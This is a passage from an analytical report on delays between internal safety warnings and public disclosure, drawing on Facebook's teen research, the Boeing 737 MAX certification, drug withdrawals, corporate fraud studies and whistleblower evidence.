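This research only partly explains Facebook's case, because it mostly concerns people who do not tell their superiors. Facebook's researchers did tell theirs, although some found it hard to make colleagues take the findings seriously. "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses," one former researcher told Wells and colleagues. The executives who received the findings had the authority to publish them and chose not to, which looks more like calculation than forced silence. Contracts and fear help explain why nobody disclosed the findings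 without their approval for almost two years.

### Sealed evidence

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that its employees are afraid to leak, but the public may still not see them. Before an American civil trial, each side must give the other its relevant documents. A protective order lets either side mark documents as confidential, so that the opposing lawyers can read them but not publish them. Both sides have reason to agree to such an order, because the company avoids publicity and the plaintiff's lawyers get the documents without arguing over each page. Nobody represents the other customers in this agreement, though they may still be using the product.

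For its 2019 series *Hidden Injustice*, Reuters examined 115 of the largest product-defect cases that federal courts had consolidated over the previous 20 years. Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of them, and in 85% of those cases they gave no explanation. The series also covered state courts, including West Virginia's lawsuit over the painkiller OxyContin, which the manufacturer settled in 2004 while evidence about the drug's marketing remained sealed. These figures don't show how many injuries earlier publication would have prevented, and some of the sealed papers may have contained little that was new.

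Redactions also affect how strong a case looks. Platformer at first thought a court would probably dismiss the states' lawsuit against Meta, but changed its view on at least one claim after reading the unredacted complaint. The complaint described internal records of millions of Instagram users under 13, whose data Meta could not legally collect without their parents' permission.

### Many readers, one leaker

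Facebook's researchers posted some of their slides on an internal message board, and the company had more than 60,000 employees in 2021. Even if only a small fraction of them read the research, Haugen was one of many who could have copied it. The others had signed similar contracts, so the contracts alone cannot explain why only she acted.

Frances Haugen probably had less to lose by speaking out than most of her colleagues did. She was about to leave Facebook, the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid provided her with lawyers, and she told The New York Times that she could support herself because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

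Many employees who read the slides may also have seen no scandal in them. Two of Facebook's researchers told Wells and colleagues that some samples were small and that it was unclear what had caused some of the effects. An employee who knew those limits could honestly have concluded that the company was studying a problem to fix it. Here again, uncertain evidence could explain why employees stayed silent, even without threats.

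Other employees may have assumed that somebody else would act. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with a person who then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only witness, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% when they thought there was one other witness and to 31% when they thought there were four others. If each witness acts independently at these rates, the chance that at least one will help barely changes, from 85% with one witness to 86% with two and 84% with five. Leaking documents is a slower and riskier decision than calling for help, but the experiment shows why a large internal readership does not guarantee that anyone will speak.

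### What happened to the research

Within weeks of the leak, Facebook restricted access to some of its internal discussion groups on safety. If each reader has a small, independent chance of leaking, such restrictions can greatly delay a leak. If that chance were 1 in 2,000 per year, the average wait would be two years with 1,000 readers and 40 years with 50. The bystander experiment suggests a smaller effect, because people in a small group feel more responsible. But they are also easier to identify, which gives them more reason to stay quiet.

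Platformer reports that Meta also sharply reduced its internal research and data sharing after Haugen's disclosures. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress about children's safety in Meta's virtual reality products. According to these documents, Meta's lawyers had advised researchers in late 2021 to involve lawyers in sensitive studies, so that legal privilege might protect the results, and to avoid words such as "illegal". DuPont's lawyers had given similar lessons on what not to write down. Meta replied that its virtual reality division had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since 2022.

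The leak cannot be the only cause of this caution, because Meta stopped Project Mercury in 2020, before Haugen gave anything to the Journal. Its lawyers also had lawsuits to worry about. George Volichenko, a data scientist who joined Instagram's teen well-being team in 2022, testified in Oakland that when he raised concerns about how few teenagers used the new safety tools, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly "to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits".

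A company that stops studying a danger also stops producing warnings about it, so there is no delay to measure, but its users are no safer. The settlement with the states partly addresses this by requiring Meta to share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation, whose scientists will not depend on the company for their jobs. Platformer cautions that it is not yet clear how much freedom they will have.

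## Regulators told too little: the Boeing 737 MAX

Facebook had no safety regulator to report its research to. Aircraft makers do, and they cannot deliver an airliner until the regulator has certified its design. But the regulator gets most of its information about a new aircraft from the company that designed it. An engineer's warning can therefore meet every formal requirement and never reach an official who would act on it. On this explanation, warnings stop between the company and the regulator, even when engineers speak up and officials have the power to ground the aircraft.

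The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented example. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 passengers and crew. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

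### What the software did

Boeing created the MAX by fitting larger engines to its existing 737. The engines' size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

Two sensors, one on each side of the nose, measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wings lose lift. When MCAS received a high reading, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the two sensors, and it could activate again after the pilots corrected it. In both accidents, that sensor gave false readings. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. Pilots could stop it by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser, but before the first crash most did not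 know MCAS existed.

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

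In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a much stronger version of MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time, up from a maximum of about 0.6 degrees in the original, and it also worked at low speed.

### Company employees who represented the regulator

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet its rules, while Boeing pays them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

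In 2015 one of these representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight of the stronger version, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

An earlier warning stopped at the same point. On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer e-mailed two test pilots about a simulator session in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the danger of a slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

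No rule required Boeing or the FAA's representatives to report the simulator result to the agency. General Motors, by contrast, missed a legal deadline when it failed to report its defective ignition switch. If the FAA were a company, a court might even find that it had known about the result all along, because its representatives knew.

### Three delays

**Mark Forkner's messages.** Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 and dealt with the FAA on training. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS, he asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the pilots' manual, saying it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign that day. But on 15 November 2016, after MCAS had activated at low speed in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that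 he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change. Two months later Forkner again asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the training material. Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in early 2019 and to the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, on 17 October 2019. They became public the next day.

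Forkner's messages are important because they show when someone at Boeing realised that the FAA had been working from a false description. They are not strictly a warning, since he did not write that the aircraft was dangerous.

Every MAX was supposed to have an alert that lit up when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than ten seconds. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which fewer than 20% had. Boeing tested and accepted the software in 2015 without noticing the error. It discovered the problem in August 2017, decided that safety did not depend on the alert and postponed the repair until 2020. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working.

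Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after the Lion Air crash, when about 200 aircraft were flying without the alert. On 6 November 2018 it sent airlines a bulletin that mentioned the alert "if the AOA indicator option is installed", which at most hinted that the alert did not work without that option. The press reported the fault at the end of April 2019, and Boeing confirmed it on 5 May.

On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated that, without a change to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2019 that an internal FAA analysis had found a high risk, but the figures became public only at a House hearing on 11 December 2019.

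| Information | Written down | Reached the FAA | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forkner's messages | 15 November 2016 | October 2019 | 18 October 2019 | 2 years 11 months |
| Inoperative alert | 10 August 2017 | About the start of November 2018 | End of April 2019 | Over 20 months |
| Risk estimate | 3 December 2018 | The FAA wrote it | 11 December 2019 | 12 months |

The delay for MCAS itself is longer because it starts with the e-mail of 1 November 2012. The hazard delay was six years, ending on 7 November 2018, when the FAA warned in an emergency directive that a false sensor reading could repeatedly force the nose down. The knowledge delay was about seven years, ending on 30 October 2019, when the simulator result became public at a House hearing. These figures overstate how long the danger lasted, since the MAX carried no paying passengers until May 2017 and the 2012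 result concerned the weaker version of MCAS. The hazard delay was about two years and five months if counted from the representative's concerns of June 2016.

### Who knew what when the aircraft crashed

| Information | Before Lion Air, October 2018 | Before Ethiopian Airlines, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second simulator result | Boeing | Boeing |
| Stronger MCAS | Boeing and some FAA flight-test staff | Boeing and the FAA |
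| Forkner's messages | Boeing | Boeing and the Justice Department |
| Inoperative alert | Boeing and its software supplier | Boeing, the supplier and the FAA |
| Risk estimate | Did not yet exist | The FAA |

Of the three pieces of information, the inoperative alert had the clearest connection to the Lion Air crash. The day before the accident, a mechanic fitted a faulty second-hand sensor to the aircraft. MCAS activated on the next flight, and the crew recovered only because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention that the crew had cut the power. A working alert could have pointed the crew and mechanics to the sensor before the aircraft took off again. Even without a repair, disclosing the fault would have let Lion Air's staff know that the absence of an alert did not mean the sensors agreed.

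If Forkner had corrected the FAA's understanding in November 2016, the agency would have had almost four months to reconsider the manual and training before it certified the MAX in March 2017. But telling pilots about MCAS might not have been enough to prevent the crashes. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had described the system to airlines and the FAA had reminded pilots how to stop it. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew did cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

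The FAA probably had to ground the aircraft to prevent the second crash, and the risk estimate mattered most in that decision. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, or 144,000 aircraft-years. Fifteen crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. The agency expected new software by July 2019. If an average of 400 aircraft flew during the seven months until then, they would accumulate about 233 aircraft-years. The chance of a crash before the repair would be about 2.4%, which made waiting seem a small risk.

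But the estimate assumed that only one crew in 100 would respond wrongly. Two Lion Air crews had already faced the problem; one crashed and the other needed a third pilot's help. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation would predict about 1.2 crashes by July. Two crews are far too few to establish a failure rate, and neither had seen the FAA's directive, but their experience and Boeing's simulator result were good reasons to doubt the assumption. The FAA had the estimate but not Boeing's test result, so nobody outside Boeing could compare the two. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

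### The criminal cases

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal that deferred prosecution. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine.

Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud that October. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after less than two hours of deliberation. The delay can still be measured from the date of his messages, but the verdict counts against blaming it on one employee's deception.

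The case against Boeing lasted much longer. In May 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to improve its compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the Justice Department decided to drop the charge in exchange for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that the judge ended the case at the government's request but made clear that he disagreed. No court has convicted Boeing or any of its employees over the crashes.

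Civil claims continued into 2026. An appeals court ruled that investors who accused Boeing of concealing safety problems had not met the standard for suing as a class, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*. A jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

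### Telling a regulator and telling the public

The FAA's conduct suggests that regulators' lack of information doesn't fully explain the delays. Boeing didn't tell the agency about the inoperative alert for nearly 15 months, but the FAA then knew about it for almost six months before the press reported it. The agency also kept its risk estimate private for a year. A draft of its emergency directive after the first crash named MCAS, but the agency deleted the name.

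The FAA also failed to share information reliably among its own officials. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told investigators in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. The FAA would not tell the House committee which senior officials had known about it. In a separate investigation, the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that FAA leaders may have obstructed a review of the crashes by the department's inspector general.

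A regulator can have good reasons to keep a preliminary estimate private. The estimate may be wrong, and companies may share less if they expect their reports to become public. But secrecy also prevents passengers and foreign regulators from acting on the estimate. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did, so some of them might have acted sooner had they seen the estimate. A report to a regulator ends the hazard delay only if somebody also tells the public, and the same is true of confidential incident reports from AI developers.

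### Boeing's defence

Boeing maintains that it disclosed MCAS to the FAA. In October 2019, it said it had briefed the agency on the final version, and that FAA staff had seen the low-speed version operate during certification flights starting in August 2016.

The DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), the Department of Transportation's watchdog, published a history of the certification that is the best test of this defence. The transportation secretary ordered it nine days after the second crash, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), and it made no recommendations. It partly supports Boeing. FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, Courthouse News reports. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes, which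 included giving the system more power to lower the nose.

FAA officials therefore approved MCAS without clearly understanding how it worked. They concentrated on features they considered riskier, such as the engines and landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. Boeing responded that it was "committed to transparency with the FAA", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). But showing a change to a test pilot is not enough if the engineer who must assess its risks isn't told.

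The two senior Republicans responsible for aviation on the House committee saw the same history as evidence that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions were at fault, according to Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing* (2020). In early 2019 the FAA's own draft review of MCAS had also found no violations. The Democratic staff argued instead that if an aircraft could meet the rules and crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate. Both sides may be right about compliance, but a company can meet every requirement and still leave its regulator badly misinformed.

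### Whether delegation caused the delay

Delegation made the gap harder to see. People who formally represented the FAA had reviewed the design and agreed to postpone the repair of the alert, so an outsider checking whether the regulator was represented in those decisions would have concluded that it was.

The FAA's reliance on Boeing employees to review the aircraft on its behalf probably caused some of the delay. The representative who raised concerns in June 2016 had to persuade colleagues at the same company, and could drop the matter when they disagreed. An FAA engineer with the same concerns could have demanded an answer before approving the aircraft.

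But replacing the representatives with government staff would not have guaranteed a different result. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the stronger MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. An FAA engineer who asked him about these risks would have learned little. Managers can also overrule independent staff, as FAA managers did with their own specialists on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. The House committee examined delegation only at Boeing, so it could not compare the company with manufacturers that used the same system without a similar result.

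The lack of a duty to disclose explains more of the delay, because Boeing was free to withhold the simulator result no matter who did the certification work. Congress addressed both problems in December 2020. It required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including information about systems that move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. It also made it illegal for manufacturers' supervisors to interfere with authorised representatives.

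## How long the delays are, in these cases and in larger samples

Seven years passed between the Boeing engineer's e-mail about the simulator session and the hearing that made the result public. That is a moderate delay among the six cases. Each delay in the table starts at the first dated document that states the danger.

| Case | First written warning | Hazard public | Knowledge public | Hazard delay | Knowledge delay | What ended the silence |
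|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco (addiction) | 17 July 1963 | 1988 | 1994 | About 25 years | About 31 years | Surgeon General's report, then a leak |
| DuPont (PFOA) | 1970 | Early 2000s | Early 2000s | About 30 years | About 30 years | Lawsuits |
| Challenger | 9 January 1978 | 28 January 1986 | 9 February 1986 | 8 years | 8 years 1 month | Accident, then a leak |
| Vioxx | 25 February 1997 | 8 February 2001 | 1 November 2004 | Almost 4 years | 7 years 8 months | FDA meeting, then a press report on internal e-mails |
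| Boeing 737 MAX | 1 November 2012 | 7 November 2018 | 30 October 2019 | 6 years | 7 years | Accident, then a House hearing |
| Facebook | October 2019 | By 2017 | September 2021 | None | 23 months | Leak |

The tobacco row covers only addiction, because doctors had published the danger of lung cancer before the memo of 1963.

None of the six organisations chose to tell the public what its own people had written. Leaks ended the knowledge delay in three cases, and lawsuits, a press report and a congressional hearing ended it in the others. Merck came closest to disclosing the danger voluntarily. It announced the VIGOR result within 18 days, but presented it as good news about naproxen.

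Accidents may also speed up the discovery of who knew of a danger. The public learned of NASA's internal warnings 12 days after the Challenger accident, and of Boeing's simulator result about a year after the FAA's directive. Without an accident, this took almost four years for Vioxx and six for nicotine. A crash brings in investigators who can demand an organisation's files, while a Surgeon General's report on nicotine covers the drug, not what the manufacturers knew. DuPont doesn't fit the pattern, because the same lawsuits exposed both the chemical and the company's papers.

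### Other starting and finishing points

Challenger's place in the table depends almost entirely on which document starts the count. If the count starts with Boisjoly's memo of July 1985, Challenger's knowledge delay falls from eight years to about six months, and it drops from third place to last. The delay for Vioxx falls to four years and eight months if the count starts with Scolnick's e-mail about the VIGOR results, and the delay for the 737 MAX falls to about three years and four months if it starts with the concerns of June 2016.

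Tobacco and DuPont have the longest delays whichever document one counts from. Even counted from the 1980 memo on addiction, the tobacco delay is 14 years, and DuPont's is more than 15 years counted from its 1984 meeting. The longest defensible figure for any of the other four cases is a little over eight years.

The choice of end date can matter just as much. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared 39 internal documents from DuPont and 3M with published research on PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. They put the gap between company and public knowledge at at least 21 years, with more than 30 for birth defects and 40 for toxicity in general, since they treat harm to people as publicly established only in 2011. But they also found a published paper from the late 1980s warning that PFOA "may represent a severe health risk". Measured from the 1970 document,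 the delay was less than 20 years for a toxicologist who read that paper and about 30 for a family drinking the water.

The delay would be about 40 years if counted from a 1961 report in the same archive, on rats' livers, by DuPont's chief toxicologist, Dorothy Hood. But that report covered several related substances, and the 1970 document is the first in the archive to call PFOA itself highly toxic.

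### Medicines: from published harm to withdrawal

Six famous cases cannot show how long the delay typically is. Medicines offer a much larger sample, because regulators keep lists of the drugs that they or the manufacturers have taken off the market. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, combined such lists with textbooks and medical databases. For each drug, they looked for the earliest published report of the side effect that led to its withdrawal and the year any country first withdrew it.

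The median gap was six years, and the middle half of the drugs fell between one and 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, and the middle half fell between zero and eight.

The study counts from the date a doctor or researcher publishes a report of harm. By then the hazard delay is over, at least for readers of medical journals, so the study measures how long companies and regulators take to act on public evidence. Vioxx stayed on sale for more than three and a half years after the FDA's public meeting, close to the median delay for drugs launched since 1960.

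Years can evidently pass even when nobody is hiding anything, partly because the evidence is often poor. For 71% of the drugs, the best evidence before withdrawal came from case reports or similarly weak studies, which seldom settle whether the drug caused the harm. Regulators also disagreed. Of the 462 drugs, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and just 43 worldwide. A long delay after an internal warning therefore doesn't prove concealment, because part of the delay might have occurred even if the warning had been public.

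The study can't show how long manufacturers knew of a side effect before anyone published it. The median time from launch to the first published report was eight years, or four for drugs launched after 1960, and an internal warning could have existed unpublished for any part of that time. The sample also leaves out every drug that stayed on sale, including those whose early reports of harm proved mistaken.

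### Frauds that insiders hide from their employers

Fraud investigators have better records of how long people can keep a secret inside an organisation. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked its members about frauds that people had committed against their employers. Each member described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and 2,402 answers were usable.

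The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years. In the 2016 edition the median was 18 months. Frauds by more senior people lasted longer, with a median of eight months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers, and 23 for owners and executives.

The delay here runs from the first dishonest act to the discovery of the fraud, usually by the employer. Discovery roughly corresponds to the point when someone writes an internal warning about a safety hazard. Even then, the public may not find out. The examiners reported that someone alerted the media in only 1% of cases, and that 35% of the organisations that did not go to the police feared bad publicity.

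The 12-month figure therefore measures how long one person can deceive an employer that wants to know the truth. DuPont's neighbours were in a weaker position because they had no access to the company's books or staff. The fraud figure is a poor guide to how long an organisation can keep a secret from outsiders, and is probably far too low.

The way the association collected its cases also affects the median duration. It asked each examiner for their largest case, which favours long frauds because they cost more. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.1 million for those that ran beyond five years. The survey also excludes undetected frauds.

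### How much fraud ever comes to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the size of that missing part using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. When the accounts of one client, the energy company Enron, turned out to be false that autumn, all of Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems, as did journalists and investors betting that the companies' share prices would fall.

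The method needs two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their existing frauds. The share of fraud that comes to light in normal times is then

share detected = rate of discovery at other companies / rate of discovery at former Andersen clients

The sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. Their published totals imply that about 51 of the Andersen clients (14.4%) had to correct misstated accounts in that period, compared with about 117 of the others (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so about a third of such misstatements would normally come out.

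The share was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 47% for securities fraud in general, and 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement. Dyck and colleagues' preferred estimate, which combines the two lower figures, is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies is fairly well supported, since they looked no more fraudulent on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. The assumption that all of their fraud was exposed is surely too strong, but if some stayed hidden, the true share of fraud detected is even lower than the estimate.

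The study also tested whether the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway. If so, fewer frauds should have been left to find at former Andersen clients between 2004 and 2006. The study found no significant difference between the groups in those years, which suggests that many of the exposed frauds would otherwise have stayed hidden.

The preferred estimate's main weakness is its definition of "fraud". It is based on 168 corrected accounts and only 21 frauds that auditors exposed, and a company can misstate its accounts without intending to deceive. The 47% figure for securities fraud is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, though even those cases were allegations that the companies settled.

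These figures are shares of cases, not durations, but if only a third of cases ever come out, the median delay has no finite value, because more than half never become public. If safety warnings surfaced as rarely as misstated accounts, the typical warning would never become public.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for safety warnings. The closest evidence comes from the chemical regulator's 1991 amnesty, which brought in 11,000 late reports. On Shapira and Zingales's figures, companies had sent in about 2,750 reports over the previous 15 years, or 20% of the combined total. The true share could be lower, because some companies may have kept quiet even during the amnesty. It could also be higher, if companies used the amnesty to send in trivial findings that the law had never required them to report.

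### Truncation

Truncation distorts the picture even if every warning will eventually surface, because the slow ones are still missing. A simple model shows how severe the bias can be. Suppose that 1,000 warnings are all written on the same day, and that each has the same chance of becoming public in any year, however old it is. The delays then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If the average delay is m years, and a researcher looks after T years, then

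share that has surfaced = 1 − e^(−T/m)

average delay among those = m − T × e^(−T/m) / (1 − e^(−T/m))

Suppose 1,000 warnings are made at the same time, their delays in becoming public are exponentially distributed with an average of ten years, and a researcher looks after five years. The share that has surfaced is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, which gives the researcher 393 well-documented cases. The average delay among those cases is 10 − 5 × 0.607/0.393, or 2.3 years, which is less than a quarter of the true average.

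| Years until the researcher looks | Share surfaced | Average delay of those warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 2.3 years |
| 20 | 86% | 6.9 years |
| 40 | 98% | 9.3 years |

Collecting more cases hardly helps. If the true average delay were 100 years instead of ten, the warnings that surfaced within five years would have an average delay of 2.5 years instead of 2.3. Telling these apart would take more than 200 surfaced cases, and would work only if delays followed the exponential model. The fraud examiners' figures fit that model fairly well. An exponential distribution with a median of 12 months would put 29% of frauds at six months or less and 3% beyond five years, while the survey found 33% and 5%.

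Facebook's documents show the same effect on a small scale. In 2022 a researcher would have known about only the three documents that Haugen leaked, whose average delay was 21 months. By the end of 2025 Béjar's e-mail and Project Mercury had also come out, and the average for all five was about 30 months. The calculation still leaves out any documents from 2019 that surface later, for example in 2040.

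Truncation may also explain part of the apparent progress with medicines. Onakpoya and colleagues searched for withdrawals up to 2014, so a drug launched in 2000 could enter their sample only if its delay was 14 years or less, while one launched in 1950 could have a delay of 60 years. The median delay for newer drugs would be lower even if regulators had not become faster.

### Warnings that no disaster followed

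Another bias arises because disasters prompt people to look for old memos, and waiting longer does not correct it. Suppose 100 manufacturers each have a memo about a fault that has a 2% chance of causing a fatal accident in any year, and that only an accident would make the memo public. After ten years, about 18 of them will have had an accident, on average in the fifth or sixth year. Anyone who collects those 18 memos will find that a fatal accident followed every warning within a decade, but will not see the 82 identical memos that are still private because no accident has occurred.

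In this example, the delay depends on how often the fault kills people, not on how secretive the manufacturers are. The same is partly true of Challenger and the 737 MAX. If the backup O-ring had also failed in April 1985, when a primary ring never sealed, the shuttle's hazard delay would have been nine months shorter, with no change in how NASA handled its warnings.

Choosing cases that ended in disaster also excludes companies that read a warning and fixed the fault, so the six cases cannot show how often managers ignore warnings or how often ignoring one leads to deaths.

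### Comparisons that hold up

Neither bias affects the individual delays. DuPont's neighbours waited about three decades, whatever else remains hidden, so delays that long are possible at a large, regulated company with a good reputation.

The contrast between DuPont and Challenger is also fairly reliable. Historians have had almost 50 years to find out about Miller's memo, so its eight-year delay isn't short merely because they looked too soon. A booster failure is obvious within seconds, while people may never trace common diseases to a chemical that slowly raises their risk. That difference explains the gap better than any difference in candour between NASA and DuPont.

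Comparisons between groups in one sample can also be reliable, if the bias affects both groups equally or works against the finding. In the survey, executives' frauds lasted almost three times as long as ordinary employees' frauds. If executives are also better at avoiding detection altogether, as seems likely, the survey understates the difference.

Facebook has the shortest delay in the table and the most recent warning, but truncation would produce this pattern even if nothing had changed since the 1960s, so these cases don't show that secrets now come out faster. The median knowledge delay of the six cases is about eight years, but all six became famous scandals, so the median should not be used as a forecast for a warning written today.

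### What a true median would require

To calculate a real median delay, researchers would need a list of warnings compiled as the warnings were written, before anybody knew which would matter. The list would have to include each warning's date, text and recipient, and the danger it described. Researchers would then check every year whether the danger and the warning had become public, and whether the organisation had fixed the problem.

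Researchers who know how many warnings are still secret can estimate the median delay without waiting for every warning to surface. In the exponential example, 95 of the 1,000 warnings become public in the first year and 86 of the remaining 905 in the second, which is 9.5% each time. At that rate, half of the 1,000 will be public after 6.9 years. The researchers could estimate that figure after five years, provided the rate stays steady, but they could not calculate the 9.5% from the published warnings alone.

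The list would also need to record which warnings proved right. Most organisations produce many false alarms, and a median that included these would mainly reflect that companies do not publish them. The useful figure is the delay for correct warnings that the organisation had not acted on.

Existing archives fall well short of a proper list of internal warnings because they come from lawsuits. Robert Bilott supplied the 39 documents that Gaber and colleagues read. The tobacco archive is far larger and less selective, but it covers only companies that lost or settled. A regulator or outside auditor with regular access to an organisation's internal reports could start a proper list, as long as it also recorded the warnings that came to nothing.

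## Whether protecting and paying whistleblowers shortens the delay

Governments have tried to make warnings public sooner by protecting, and in some cases paying, employees who report wrongdoing. Both measures should work if the delays occur because employees are silenced. They should make little difference if people fail to recognise danger, because an engineer who regards burned O-rings as acceptable sees nothing to report. Some employers expect such laws to do harm, because the laws may encourage false accusations and anonymous complaints from staff who could have talked to a manager.

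A whistleblower law could produce more reports, earlier reports or earlier publication, and one of these can happen without the others. Suppose ten employees each tell a regulator about a different hidden danger, two years after learning of it. The regulator investigates each report for a year and then publishes its findings. A reward that persuades ten more employees to report other dangers, also after two years, doubles the number of dangers the public hears about, but the public does not hear about the first ten any sooner. If the extra reports stretch each investigation to 18 months, the public hears about the first ten six months later than it would have without the reward.

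Most research measures the number of reports, and nearly all of it concerns fraud.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In the best-known study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from investors' lawsuits and excluded those that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first prompted the fraud's exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower.

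The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. The table shows who exposed most of the other 152, with the median length of each group's frauds from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), *Internet Appendix for “Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?”*

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Median length of the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 17 months |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) | 14.5% | 15 months |
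| Financial analysts | 14% | 9 months |
| Journalists | 13% | 16 months |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13% | 14 months |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 14 months |
| The SEC | 7% | 23 months |
| Law firms | 3% | 28 months |

Employees exposed more of these frauds than anyone else, and more than twice as many as the SEC, the agency responsible for policing them. Their true share is probably higher, because if an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the study credited the reporter.

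In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The American government pays many medical bills, so health care fraud often takes public money. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues over such a fraud on the government's behalf can keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Two employees in the sample received $35 million each, and a third received $70 million.

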